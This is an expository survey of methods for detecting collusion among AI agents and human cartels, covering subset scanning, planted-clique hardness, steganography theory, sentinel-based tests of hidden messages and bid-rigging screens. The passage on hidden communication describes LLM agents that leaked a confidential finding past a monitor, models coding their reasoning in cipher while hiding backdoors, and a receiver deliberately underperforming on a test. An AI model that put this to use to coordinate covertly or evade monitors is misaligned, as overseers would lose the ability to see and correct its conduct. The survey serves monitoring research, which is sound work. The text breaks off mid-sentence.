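Take six agents with scores of 2.1, 1.8, 1.6, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.6, and let σ be 1. There are 56 possible coalitions that leave at least one outsider, but only four candidates remain after sorting:

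| Candidate coalition | D | log Λ |
|---|---|---|
| Top two | 1.68 | 1.87 |
| Top three | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Top four | 1.85 | 2.28 |
| Top five | 1.72 | 1.23 |

The top three agents fit best. The data are about 20 (e³) times more probable if those three collude than if nobody does. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the monitor picked the most suspicious of 56 groups after seeing the scores. The monitor should set its alarm threshold by checking how often honest agents produce a ratio that high.

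This shortcut is an example of linear-time subset scanning, which Neill introduced in 2012. He showed that for many scoring functions, the highest-scoring subset always consists of the top items in some ranking, so a search needs to check only about n subsets instead of 2ⁿ. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) applies the idea to committees of three to eight language-model agents. The scores come from activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. One of the paper's scans identified the colluders exactly without being given their number, while a rule that assumed two colluders did badly on larger coalitions. However, the scores were unusually clean because the probes mostly detected which agents had been instructed to collude.

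### The highest score or the sum?

A coalition can concentrate the evidence of its collusion in one member or spread it thinly over many. Rose and colleagues also prove that if only one member shows any evidence, the generalised likelihood-ratio test reduces to checking the highest score. The monitor raises an alarm if that score is at least √(2 log η) standard deviations above the honest average, where η is the likelihood ratio it requires.

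With 100 honest agents, the highest score exceeds 3.0 about one time in eight. To keep the chance of a false alarm to at most 5%, a monitor that looks for a single outlier must set its threshold at 3.28. Thirty colluders whose scores are each higher by 1 will often all stay below that threshold. But the sum of 100 honest scores has a standard deviation of 10, so the colluders' combined increase of 30 raises the sum by three standard deviations.

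With both tests set to 5% false alarms, they catch the following shares of coalitions:

| Coalition among 100 agents | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 colluders, each higher by 4 | 95% | 20% |
| 30 colluders, each higher by 1 | 31% | 91% |

Addario-Berry and colleagues show that the monitor should switch tests at a coalition size of around √n, which is 10 for 100 agents. For coalitions well below that size, it should look for extreme scores, and the smallest shift it can detect hardly depends on the number of colluders. For coalitions well above √n, the sum is nearly as good as any test, and doubling the number of colluders halves the shift needed for detection.

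They also write down the test with the lowest possible risk for a known shift μ. It averages the likelihood ratio over all N possible coalitions S, each with K members:

L = (1/N) Σ exp(μx_S − Kμ²/2),

where x_S is the sum of the scores in S. The monitor raises an alarm if L exceeds 1. If μ is tiny, each exponential is nearly a straight line, every agent counts equally, and the test is almost the same as adding up all the scores. If μ is large, the coalition with the highest total dominates the average. The best test therefore changes with μ, which the monitor doesn't know. In experiments by Rose and colleagues, no single statistic won on every task.

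Computation is not the obstacle here. The average over all coalitions of 10 among 100 agents has 17 trillion terms, but a recursion that adds one agent at a time computes it exactly in about a thousand steps. The number of possible coalitions is also an unreliable guide to how much evidence the monitor needs. Addario-Berry and colleagues construct cases in which allowing more coalitions reduces the risk from nearly 1 to nearly 0. This is possible because the risk is an average, so many coalitions that are easy to detect can outweigh a few that are hard to detect.

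All these shortcuts require independent scores. If some scores rise and fall together, the monitor has to judge each one against those that normally move with it, so how much an agent adds to the evidence depends on who else is in the group. As a result, the k agents with the highest scores may not be the group with the strongest evidence against it.

### When only the relations look unusual

Now suppose the monitor has no individual scores and only knows which pairs of agents are linked. Two agents might be linked, for example, if their bids moved together more often than a typical pair's. In the planted clique problem, each pair of honest agents is linked with probability 1/2, independently of all other pairs. The members of a randomly chosen coalition of k agents are all linked to each other. The monitor must decide whether such a coalition exists, or find its members.

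In a group of 10,000 agents with 50 colluders, an honest agent has about 5,000 links, with a standard deviation of 50. A colluder has about 25 more, which is well within the normal range. The total number of links doesn't reveal the coalition either, because the coalition adds about 600 to a total of 25 million, whose standard deviation is about 3,500.

Yet anyone who looked at the right 50 agents would find overwhelming evidence. Kunisky and Mao (2026) note in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* that the largest clique in an honest network of n agents has about 2 log₂ n members when n is large. For 10,000 agents this is about 27, which is an overestimate at this size, since the chance that an honest network contains even one clique of 22 is about 0.3%. An exhaustive search could therefore recognise any coalition somewhat larger than 27,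 but there are about 10⁸⁰ groups of 27 to check.

Fast methods need larger coalitions, and the smallest coalition each can find grows at least as fast as √n, where n is the number of agents. Counting each agent's links works reliably only when several hundred of 10,000 agents are colluding. Computing the largest eigenvalue of the table of links, a standard method from linear algebra, works from about √n colluders, or 100. A message-passing method, which repeatedly updates a suspicion score for each agent using the scores of the others, works down to 0.61√n, or 61.

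In September 2026, Kunisky and Mao reduced this to 0.33√n, or about 33 agents. Their method gives each pair of agents a value of +1 if they have a link and −1 if they don't. It then takes a small pattern of pairs, such as a branching tree, multiplies the values of the pairs in it, and adds up these products over all the places where the pattern fits. The products tend to cancel out in an honest network, but every product inside a clique is +1, so they add up. The running time grows like n²·³⁷, compared with roughly n² for message passing.

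More computing time can reduce the limit to any fixed fraction of √n. For example, reaching 0.15√n takes about n³·²⁵ steps, and reaching 0.08√n takes about n⁴·². But no known fast algorithm finds coalitions that grow more slowly than √n, even though the data are sufficient to identify those larger than 2 log₂ n. This is the best-known example of a statistical-computational gap.

### How much the gap matters at realistic sizes

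For 10,000 agents, brute force can close the gap. Kunisky and Mao describe a trick from the 1990s in which the monitor guesses a few members of the coalition and keeps only the agents with links to all of them. If the monitor guesses three members correctly, about seven in eight honest agents drop out while the other colluders all remain. For a coalition of 27, that leaves 24 colluders among some 1,270 agents, and message passing can just barely find them. A random guess of three agents is right about once in 57 million tries. At roughly 1.6 million steps per try, a computer that performs a billion steps a second would need about a day.

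This estimate is rough because the limits for message passing apply to very large networks and may be too optimistic for one with 1,270 agents. The monitor could compensate by guessing a fourth member, which would make the search roughly a hundred times longer but still feasible on a cluster.

The same method fails with a million agents. An exhaustive search could identify a coalition of somewhat more than 40, but the monitor would have to guess roughly nine members correctly before message passing could find the rest, and a random guess would succeed about once in 10⁴⁰ tries. A coalition of 700 would still be easy to find. Small coalitions in very large populations are therefore computationally hard to detect, at least if links between honest agents are random.

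### Is the gap real?

Nobody has proved that the gap exists. The planted clique conjecture states that no fast algorithm can detect a coalition whose size grows like n to some power below 1/2. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could find the largest clique in any network and the conjecture would be false. A proof of the conjecture would therefore prove that P ≠ NP. But P ≠ NP is not known to imply the conjecture, because it only guarantees hardness in the worst case.

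The evidence that the problem is hard comes from decades of failed attempts and from proofs that rule out particular kinds of algorithm. Kunisky and Mao list results against random local search, methods that only use averages over the data, and sum-of-squares, a powerful family of optimisation methods, though the sum-of-squares result doesn't quite cover the whole range. Another result concerns low-degree polynomials, which include all methods that count small patterns in the network.

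Researchers often treat the failure of low-degree polynomials as a sign that every fast method fails. Choi, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems*, explicitly adopt this as a conjecture, but they also cite counterexamples, some from 2025 and 2026, which show that it needs extra assumptions. The counterexamples weaken the general argument but don't provide a faster way to find planted cliques. Kunisky and Mao's improvement doesn't contradict the conjecture, since it changes only the constant in front of √n. It does show that the best known method is a poor guide to the exact limit. The inventors of message passing had asked whether 0.61√n was a fundamental barrier for the fastest algorithms, and it isn't if matrix multiplication is as fast as many computer scientists expect.

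### Which patterns have a gap?

Real colluders are rarely all linked to one another, and any two of them may be only somewhat more likely to be linked than other pairs of agents. Finding such a group is called the planted dense subgraph problem. Choi and colleagues study a closely related problem in which every pair of agents has a score, and certain pairs have scores that are higher by μ. They work out how large μ must be for various patterns of higher-scoring pairs, and show that the results also apply to yes-or-no links under suitable conditions.

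The table gives some of their thresholds for n agents, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors:

| Pairs with higher scores | Shift needed by the best test | Shift needed by fast tests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent paired with all the others | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| A chain or ring, each member paired with the next | 1 | 1 |
| All pairs within a coalition of k | smaller of n/k² and 1/√k | smaller of n/k² and 1 |
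| All pairs within each of g coalitions of k | smaller of n/(gk²) and 1/√k | smaller of n/(gk²) and 1 |

The thresholds above which fast algorithms can detect coalitions are conjectural. A ringleader who coordinates with everybody is easy to detect. A chain of colluders is hard to detect because there is too little information, so unlimited computing power would hardly help. Only tightly knit coalitions have a gap between what unlimited computing power could detect and what fast algorithms can.

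The formulas for a coalition of k among n agents correspond to three tests. Adding up all the pair scores requires a shift of about n/k², and looking for the single highest pair score requires a shift of about 1. Searching through all groups of k agents requires a shift of only about 1/√k, but takes too long. Once k exceeds n^(2/3), which is about 460 for 10,000 agents, adding up the scores works as well as the search, so the gap disappears.

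However, the sum is reliable only if the monitor knows exactly what total to expect from honest agents. In the planted clique example with 10,000 agents, a coalition of 200 adds about 10,000 links, which is nearly three standard deviations. Honest agents would produce the same excess if the probability of a link between them were 0.5002 instead of 0.5. Colluders could also keep the total normal by avoiding links with outsiders. Choi and colleagues assume that pairs outside the coalition behave just as they would without it, so their results don't cover this tactic.

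### More data can replace computation

Suppose 100 agents among a million collude, and this raises the score of every pair within the coalition. Bounds by Addario-Berry and colleagues imply that no test is reliable if the increase is below 0.29, and that an exhaustive search is fairly reliable if it is above 0.69. A fast monitor could check only the highest of the 500 billion pair scores. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would need an increase of about 3.7 to have an even chance of catching the coalition.

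If the monitor combines each pair's scores over many rounds, the shift grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The fast test therefore needs between 30 and 160 times as many rounds as the exhaustive search. A monitor that watches millions of auctions a day may be able to collect that many. This works only if the coalition keeps the same members and methods throughout, and if honest pairs have no lasting relations of their own, since extra rounds would make those stand out more clearly too.

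### What a hardness proof for collusion would need

To show that a collusion problem is hard on average, a researcher could reduce the planted clique problem to it. This would require a fast procedure that turns a network into market data, such as a table of bids, without knowing whether the network contains a planted clique. The data must have almost exactly the distribution that the market model gives for honest agents if there is no planted clique, and for a market with a coalition if there is one. The procedure must also work for cliques much smaller than √n, where the conjecture applies. A fast collusion detector with 5% false alarms and 5% misses would then detect planted cliques nearly as reliably, which would contradict the conjecture.

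This is much more demanding than proving NP-hardness. Maymin only had to turn solvable formulas into one kind of market and unsolvable formulas into another, however strange those markets were. Here the random markets must match a stated model of honest and collusive behaviour. Independent links are a poor model of most markets, because if A's bids move with B's, and B's move with C's, then A's probably move with C's too.

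Researchers have found reductions of this type for several statistical problems. Among those listed by Kunisky and Mao, the closest to collusion is sparse principal component analysis, the task of finding a small group of variables that fluctuate together. The variables could be the prices set by different agents, with the colluders following a shared signal. But this model requires honest agents' prices to fluctuate independently, and none of the listed problems includes agents that react to one another's bids.

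### Reviewer rings in conference data

Peer review offers a more realistic test than random networks. At computer science conferences, reviewers bid on the papers they want to review, and many of them have also submitted papers. In a collusion ring, reviewers bid on one another's papers, hoping to be assigned to them and recommend acceptance. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (Jecmen, Shah and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such rings can be detected from the bids alone.

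They used two datasets. One contains real bids from AAMAS 2021, a conference on autonomous agents, with 596 reviewers and 526 papers. The other, S2ORC, has 2,483 reviewers and 2,446 papers, with artificial bids designed to resemble those at a large machine-learning conference. They assumed all the original bidders were honest, then added rings. In each trial, they picked k authors at random and added bids between them until the ring reached a chosen density, the share of possible reviewer-to-author bids within the group that were actually made. They ran 50 trials for each combination of size and density.

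The detectors search for unusually dense groups without taking the size of the ring as an input. One finds the group with the most bids per member. Another gives higher scores to groups with more bids than a fixed baseline would predict. A third, TellTail, compares each group's bids with the number expected from its members' overall activity. It had previously detected fake followers on Twitter.

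When 10 colluders bid on all of one another's papers, the group named by the best detector overlapped with the true ring by only 31% on average. Overlap is the number of reviewers in both groups divided by the number in at least one. For example, if a detector names 10 people, including five of the 10 colluders, the overlap is 33%. The detector TellTail did much better on larger, denser rings.

Part of the problem is a lack of information. Honest reviewers in the same field often bid on one another's papers, so many innocent groups are as dense as a small ring. No algorithm can distinguish a ring from such a group by size and density alone. In the AAMAS data, however, no honest group of 8 to 12 reviewers had bids between all its members, yet no detector reliably found rings of that kind.

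This second failure comes from measures that rank the wrong groups highest, which faster computers wouldn't fix. The program that finds the group with the most bids per member is exact and fast, but the group it returns is usually far too large. With another detector, extra searching produced groups that scored higher on its measure but overlapped less with the true ring. Exhaustive search, however, did become impractical. On a server with 112 processors, Jecmen and colleagues could not finish counting the dense groups of some sizes within 24 hours.

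Rings that escaped all the detectors still had up to 30% of their papers assigned to a colluding reviewer in the AAMAS data and 24% in S2ORC. Real rings may be even harder to find, because the experiment chose its colluders at random, while colluders who work in the same field have an innocent reason to bid on one another's papers. Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as how closely a paper matches the reviewer's own publications, so that a monitor can pick out bids that shared interests don't explain.

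## Can a monitor that reads every message miss hidden communication?

A monitor that reads every message can still miss hidden communication, because colluders can disguise their messages as ordinary ones. Messages give the monitor something to check besides unusual bids, but disguised messages may contain no evidence of the hidden content, or evidence that takes too much computation to find. In either case, the monitor can sometimes still detect the communication by also examining what the recipients do.

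### The prisoners' problem

*Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002) traces the scientific study of hidden messages to a problem Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but the warden reads everything they send each other. If he finds a code or an encrypted text, he puts both in solitary confinement. Encryption alone doesn't help, because it hides what a message means but not that there is a secret. The prisoners need messages that look like ordinary prison correspondence.

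AI agents are in the same position as the prisoners when a monitor reads their messages. The warden could prevent the escape by banning all correspondence, but an operator usually can't ban messages between agents, because they need to communicate to do their work.

### How much evidence the messages contain

Let P(x) be the probability that an ordinary message is x, and Q(x) the probability that a message with hidden content is x. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring how far apart the two distributions are by their relative entropy,

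D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all possible messages. If P and Q are identical, every ratio is 1, every logarithm is 0, and D is 0. Otherwise D is positive. Suppose, for example, that half of all ordinary messages have an even number of words, that 52.2% of messages with hidden content do, and that they differ in no other way. Then D is about 0.001.

D limits how well any test can perform. A test amounts to a list A of messages that raise an alarm. Its false-alarm rate α is P(A), the probability that an ordinary message is on the list, and its miss rate β is 1 − Q(A). Adding them gives

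α + β = 1 − [Q(A) − P(A)].

The monitor wants the list that makes the bracket as large as possible. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the bracket can't exceed √(D/2) for any list. The relative entropies of independent messages add up, so m messages have a relative entropy of mD, and

α + β ≥ 1 − √(mD/2).

With D = 0.001, the two errors add up to at least 0.78 after 100 messages (√0.05 is about 0.22), compared with 1 for a monitor that ignores the data. After 2,000 messages the square root reaches 1 and the bound falls to zero, so it no longer excludes even a perfect test. That doesn't mean a perfect test exists. In the word-count example, the best a monitor can do is count the messages with an even number of words, and the table shows how its errors compare with the bound:

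| Messages | Lower bound on α + β | α + β for the best test in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.32 |
| 5,400 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.03 |

The evidence accumulates because the excess of even-length messages grows in proportion to m, while its random variation grows only in proportion to √m. When D is small, the monitor needs about 5.4/D messages to keep both error rates at 5%. That is 5,400 messages if D is 0.001 and 5.4 million if D is a millionth. Evidence fails to accumulate only when D = 0, because every message is then exactly as probable with hidden content as without it. The Oxford computer scientist Christian Schroeder de Witt told Scientific American that in that case "you cannot rely on statistical analysis" to uncover the secret.

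Detection also gets much harder if only some messages carry hidden content. If one in ten does, the excess shrinks to a tenth, and the monitor needs a hundred times as many messages, 540,000 instead of 5,400. By then, the colluders will have sent 54,000 messages with hidden content.

All these figures assume an ideal monitor that knows both distributions exactly. They also assume independent messages. In a conversation, each message depends on the earlier ones, so a monitor would have to compare whole conversations.

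### Differences that no feasible test can find

Cachin's bound puts no limit on the monitor's computing power. Hopper and colleagues give a definition that does, based on a game. The monitor, called the warden, first collects as many ordinary messages as he likes, following any possible conversation history. He then chooses a text to be hidden, receives messages from a source that either hides it or doesn't, and has to guess which.

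The warden's advantage, 1 − (α + β) in the notation above, is how much more often he reports hidden content when there is some than when there is none. Hiding counts as secure if every fast warden's advantage becomes negligible as the prisoners use longer secret keys, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other inverse power of the key length k.

Under this definition, D can be well above zero while the errors of every feasible test still add up to almost exactly 1.

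Hopper and colleagues prove that secure hiding in this sense is possible if and only if one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large prime numbers is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and if P equalled NP, they wouldn't. Even then, hiding with D = 0 would still be possible, because its security doesn't depend on how hard anything is to compute.

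The coalitions in the previous section were hard to find because random links between honest agents concealed them by chance. Agents that can use cryptography don't have to rely on chance, because they can choose a problem that is hard on average. In a paper on the *Accepted Papers* (2026) list of FOCS, a leading theoretical computer science conference, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir show that, under cryptographic assumptions, reading transcripts alone cannot rule out covert coordination between AI agents.

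### What the theorems leave open

These theorems show that undetectable messages are possible, not that real agents send them. The proof by Hopper and colleagues assumes that the prisoners share a secret key and that no message ever has a probability of one half or more. It also assumes that the prisoners can sample from the exact distribution of ordinary messages. Hopper and colleagues consider this assumption the weakest point of their methods, because a person may be unable to do this and a real warden would exploit that. Language models are better at it than people because they produce text by sampling from a distribution they compute.

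An operator could try to prevent undetectable communication by, for example, restricting agents to short standard forms in which almost every entry is predictable, though this would make the agents less useful. Preventing agents from sharing a key in advance may not be enough, because, as Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, undetectable communication doesn't require a shared key if the messages vary enough.

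Agents may not need cryptography to get past a particular monitor. In experiments in *Despite Instructions* (2026), several pairs of language-model agents learned through repeated interaction to pass on a confidential finding, even though they had instructions not to disclose it and a monitor read every message. This result is much weaker than a proof about all monitors, because a better monitor might have caught the leak.

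The definitions above also assume that the monitor only reads messages. They leave out the evidence a monitor can get by altering messages and watching how the agents respond, or by examining the models' internal activity with activation probes.

An operator that can't eliminate hidden communication might try to limit it to a harmless amount, as Butler Lampson suggested in 1973 for programs that process a customer's confidential data and might leak some of it to their owner. Schroeder de Witt argues that this may not limit the harm if the communicating parties are strategic, because they can use the remaining capacity to transmit the most damaging fact. A single bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question, can reveal whether somebody is likely to default on a loan. In the advertising auction, an agent could use one bit to tell a partner whether to hold back in the next round.

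Lampson's approach still works when the harm is spread over many details, as it might be in the theft of a whole customer database. Schroeder de Witt also expects more capable AI to help covert communicators more than monitors. He gives reasons but no measurements. Much depends on what a monitor can observe besides the messages, because a single hidden bit that can do serious harm should also change what the recipient does.

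### Testing what a message is worth to its recipient

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this idea into a test. They start from the problem that Cachin's measure requires a known distribution of ordinary messages, which nobody has for text written by language models. Collecting innocent examples to estimate this distribution is circular, because the monitor would already have to know which texts are innocent. Normal text also varies a lot between models. Looking for strange wording doesn't solve the problem, since hidden content can look normal and strange wording can be a harmless by-product of training.

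Their test instead compares two agents. One is the receiver, which may know how to read the hidden content. The other is a trusted "sentinel" with similar abilities but no knowledge of any code. The monitor gives both the same task, first without the message and then with it. Let R be the improvement in the receiver's performance and S the improvement in the sentinel's. The steganographic gap is R − S. Dividing it by R gives the normalised gap,

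1 − S/R,

which is the share of the message's usefulness that is available to the receiver but not to the sentinel.

Suppose the task is to predict which of the three colluding bidders will win the next advertising slot. Without the message, the receiver and the sentinel are each right a third of the time. With it, the receiver is right 93% of the time and the sentinel 39%. R is then 60 percentage points, S is 6, and the normalised gap is 0.9. A couple of dozen replayed messages would be enough to reveal this difference, even if D were zero. This is consistent with Cachin's bound, which concerns tests of the messages alone, because the receiver's decisions give the monitor information that it couldn't extract from the text.

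Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on models that wrote coded reasoning for their own use, so the sender and receiver were the same model. They consider the extension to two agents trivial, but didn't test it. In one experiment, they trained models to use code words while keeping track of a series of coin flips. The normalised gap was close to zero when the sentinel was identical to the receiver, and 0.92 when the receiver used the largest set of code words and the sentinel had learned none.

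In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while hiding a backdoor in a program. A sentinel and a second agent each tried to recover the secret input that would activate the backdoor. The gap between their results grew as GPT-4.1 received more training in the cipher. The gap was smaller for sentinels based on GPT-4.1 than for those based on the newer GPT-5, possibly because models from the same family behave similarly, so the most capable model may not make the best sentinel.

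When the researchers made the sentinel reason for longer about the coin-flip texts, which used a simple code, it worked out the code words more often and the gap shrank. But no feasible amount of extra reasoning would let it detect messages hidden in a way that meets Hopper and colleagues' definition.

Whether a monitor detects the gap also depends on which task it tries. In one test, the researchers scrambled the words of some texts but left the numbers readable. When the task was to answer the original question, the gap was near zero because the numbers were enough to answer it. When the task was to detect remarks about being under evaluation, the gap rose sharply as they scrambled more of the words.

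A message with a gap of zero can still be harmful. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from the summary alone. In the training data, lenders always rejected English applicants and always accepted Welsh ones. The researchers penalised the model for mentioning nationality, but rewarded it for writing negatively about English applicants and positively about Welsh ones. An untrained model could use the tone of the summaries to predict the decisions with 88% accuracy, the same as the trained model. The gap was therefore not positive, so the summaries don't count as steganographic under this definition, even though someone checking the lender for discrimination would want to know about them.

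The test works only if the monitor can intercept messages, replay them and safely observe the receiver's decisions. A company that runs all the agents can do this, but the website in the advertising auction can't rerun the agents of twenty other companies. The effects of a message must also show up during the test, so the test will miss a receiver that stores the information and acts on it months later. Schroeder de Witt doubts that monitors will always see the effects in time to prevent harm.

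A receiver that suspects a test could perform badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues think this would be harder than in most tests, because ignoring the message completely would look suspicious. The receiver would have to match the sentinel's performance without knowing how good the sentinel is. The test can also raise false alarms, because the sentinel may be less capable than the receiver. A performance gap that persists with several strong sentinels is better evidence, but agents from different companies may have legitimate background knowledge that makes a message more useful to them.

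### Collusion without a hidden message

None of these methods can detect tacit collusion, because there is no hidden message to find. Suppose the website publishes the winner of every auction, and the top three bidders have learned to take turns in alphabetical order of their companies' names. Each has found that winning out of turn leads to several expensive auctions. They all know the order and can see who won last, so they don't need to send each other messages.

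Schroeder de Witt's argument helps explain how agents might settle on such a rule. Agents with similar knowledge of the world can often guess which option the others will find most obvious, so they need to communicate less. For a simple rotation, they may not need to communicate at all.

Replaying the agents' messages to a sentinel wouldn't help, because the messages are no more useful to the colluders than to anyone else. The remaining evidence is in the bids and prices, where competition authorities have long looked for signs of human cartels.

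## How do authorities detect human cartels, and how do cartels respond?

Authorities detect human cartels through confessions, complaints and screens, which are statistics computed from prices or bids that flag markets worth investigating. A laptop can run most screens on thousands of auctions in seconds. But the results are hard to interpret, because honest firms can produce the same patterns as a cartel, and a cartel that knows about a screen can change its bids to avoid being flagged.

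Much of the research concerns procurement auctions, in which firms bid for a job such as resurfacing a road. The lowest bidder wins and receives the amount it bid. A cartel chooses the winner in advance, and its other members often submit phoney higher bids to make the auction look competitive.

### Why bids alone are not enough

An authority can learn little about collusion from a bid unless it knows something about the firm's costs. Suppose a firm bids $100,000 against two rivals, and each extra $1,000 on its bid takes away 5% of its chance of beating each of them. If it competes with both, its most profitable markup is $10,000, so the job must cost it $90,000. If it colludes with one and competes only with the other, its most profitable markup is $20,000, so the job must cost it $80,000. Both explanations fit the bid, and the authority can't tell which is right because it can't see the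 firm's cost.

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, prove that any set of bids that fits their model of competition could also have come from a cartel, if the authority observes no differences in firms' costs and the cartel leaves out at least one firm. To tell the two apart, the authority needs more information, such as how far each firm is from each job, rather than more computing power.

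### Losing bids that ignore costs

When firms bid honestly, a firm next door to a building site should usually bid less than a firm 100 miles away, even if both lose to a third. A fake bid only has to be higher than the chosen winner's, so it may be unrelated to distance.

Porter and Zona (1993), in *Detection of Bid Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, looked for this difference in auctions for state highway contracts. They fitted one statistical model to predict which firm would bid lowest and another to predict the ranking of the bids. If firms compete, costs should matter in the same way in both models. The ranking of bids depended on costs for firms outside the suspected cartel, but not for the cartel's higher bids.

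An honest firm can produce the same pattern if it is bidding against a cartel. *Screening Adaptive Cartels* (Ortner, Chassang and colleagues, 2022) points out that the firm's best bid then depends on what it expects the cartel to do, and its own costs may matter much less.

### Bids that are related to each other

Bajari and Ye test whether firms' bids are related in ways that costs don't explain. If firms compete, their bids should be independent of one another after accounting for everything publicly known about costs (conditional independence). Costs should also affect all firms' bids in the same way, so that two firms that swapped costs would swap bids (exchangeability).

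"Deciding Between Competition and Collusion" applied two tests for collusion to bids on seal coating contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. Seal coating is a cheap treatment that extends the life of a road. The paper predicted each bid from factors such as the firm's distance from the job and how busy it was, then checked whether two firms' prediction errors were correlated and whether each factor had the same effect on both firms' bids.

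Of the 23 pairs of firms that had met in at least four auctions, four failed the independence test at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about one. Three of those pairs rarely met and worked in different parts of the market. The fourth had met 67 times, and the two firms' errors had a correlation of −0.52, so when one bid unusually high, the other tended to bid unusually low, as phoney bidding would produce. Another pair failed the exchangeability test, and the owners of both firms had been punished for rigging seal-coat bids in the 1980s.

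Yet Bajari and Ye concluded that competition was the better explanation. They asked two industry experts which markups were realistic, and collusion by either pair would have implied markups much higher than the experts thought plausible.

Innocent firms can fail these tests if the authority's model leaves out a cost the firms know about. For example, two firms that rely on the same subcontractor's quote tend to bid high or low together. An early version of the analysis produced many failures, and contractors explained that it had ignored how familiar each firm was with a state's regulations.

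A cartel's bids can also satisfy both conditions if every firm in the market works out its competitive bid and multiplies it by 1.1. Bajari and Ye knew of no real cartel that had done this.

### Bids that are too close together

Variance screens flag bids that are unusually similar. The usual statistic is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the bids divided by their mean. A related screen uses the relative margin, which is the gap between the two lowest bids divided by the standard deviation of the losing bids. When a cartel's phoney bids cluster just above the chosen winner's, the coefficient of variation is low and the relative margin is high.

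Here are two invented auctions with five bids each, in thousands of dollars:

| | Honest firms | Cartel |
|---|---|---|
| Bids | 88, 93, 97, 104, 118 | 110, 113, 114, 114, 115 |
| Mean | 100 | 113.2 |
| Standard deviation | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| Coefficient of variation | 11.6% | 1.7% |
| Winning margin | 5 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of losing bids | 11.0 | 0.8 |
| Relative winning margin | 0.5 | 3.7 |

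Both statistics make the second auction look suspicious, but neither proves collusion. Honest firms that buy asphalt from the same plant may have nearly identical costs and so submit nearly identical bids. If one of them also has a depot beside the road, it can win by a clear margin.

The Swiss competition commission, COMCO, used these two statistics to uncover a cartel of road builders in the See-Gaster region. According to *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (Wallimann, Imhof and Huber, 2020), the members met once or twice a month with a list of upcoming contracts, and each firm marked the ones it wanted with one or two stars. They chose a winner for each contract, and the others generally bid at least 2–3% more than the winner.

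COMCO opened an investigation of six firms in 2013, mainly because of a statistical screen of bids from 2004 to 2010. It later added two firms that the screen had missed, one because it was small and the other because it hadn't bid in the auctions analysed. COMCO found that the cartel had tried to rig at least 200 contracts, and fined its members more than 5 million francs in 2016. However, the cartel had stopped in June 2009, after COMCO searched firms in another canton, so the screen detected it only after it had ended.

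### A gap above the winning bid

Close bids can be suspicious, but so can a lack of them. Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, found surprisingly few bids just above the winning one in Japanese auctions for public works. For each bidder, they computed

Δ = (own bid − lowest other bid) / reserve price,

where the reserve price is the most the buyer will pay. Δ is negative for the winner and positive for the losers. Their data cover about 7,100 city auctions and 78,000 national ones, and both sets have a gap in the distribution of Δ around zero.

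This pattern is suspicious because the winners could have charged more. A firm that wins 100 contracts at $100,000 each, and would still have won them all at $101,000, has given up $100,000. More generally, if a firm could raise its bids by 1% and lose less than 1% of its contracts, it would take in at least as much money for less work. This argument doesn't depend on what the work costs, so this test avoids the main difficulty with the earlier tests.

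Chassang and colleagues also compared bids before and after Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms. The gap disappeared in three groups. The fourth initially denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding for some time. Rounded bids and later renegotiation of prices don't explain the gap.

Innocent explanations remain possible. A firm may be bidding badly, for instance by following a rule of thumb. It may also be keen to win because the experience will make later jobs cheaper, which the model of Chassang and colleagues assumes doesn't happen. But the experience would have to be worth more than the entire cost of the job to justify giving up the money.

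Cartel members often take turns winning, like the three agents in the advertising auction, so rotation is another common warning sign. But honest firms may also alternate, because a busy firm bids higher. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares firms that barely won with firms that barely lost. If the firms compete, luck largely decides such close contests, so the winners should be no less busy than the losers. A cartel that avoids close bids leaves this test with little data.

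### Cartels with outsiders

A cartel is incomplete if it faces competition from outside firms, and those firms' bids can hide the cartel's pattern. If two outsiders bid 95 and 126 in the cartel auction above, the coefficient of variation rises from 1.7% to 8.2%, much closer to the 11.6% for honest firms.

Wallimann, Imhof and Huber solve this problem by computing the screens for every subgroup of three or four bids. In the example, the three most similar bids have a coefficient of variation of 0.5% even with the outsiders present, compared with 4.9% for the three most similar honest bids. A random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classifies the auction using each screen's mean, median, minimum and maximum over all the subgroups.

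The number of subgroups grows slowly enough to check them all:

| Bidders | Groups of three | Groups of four | Total | Groups of any size from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 210 | 330 | 1,013 |
| 50 | 19,600 | 230,300 | 249,900 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

The method can ignore larger groups because any three or four members of a cartel may have suspiciously similar bids. In the planted clique problem, a small group of agents who are all linked to each other is not evidence of collusion, because honest agents often form such groups. With 50 bidders, however, some trios of honest bids will also be very close by chance, so the lowest value becomes less informative.

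Wallimann and colleagues tested the method on bids from See-Gaster and another Swiss cartel in Graubünden. The data include 310 auctions with only cartel members, 287 with a cartel and outsiders, and 2,398 competitive ones. The table shows how often three methods classified auctions correctly:

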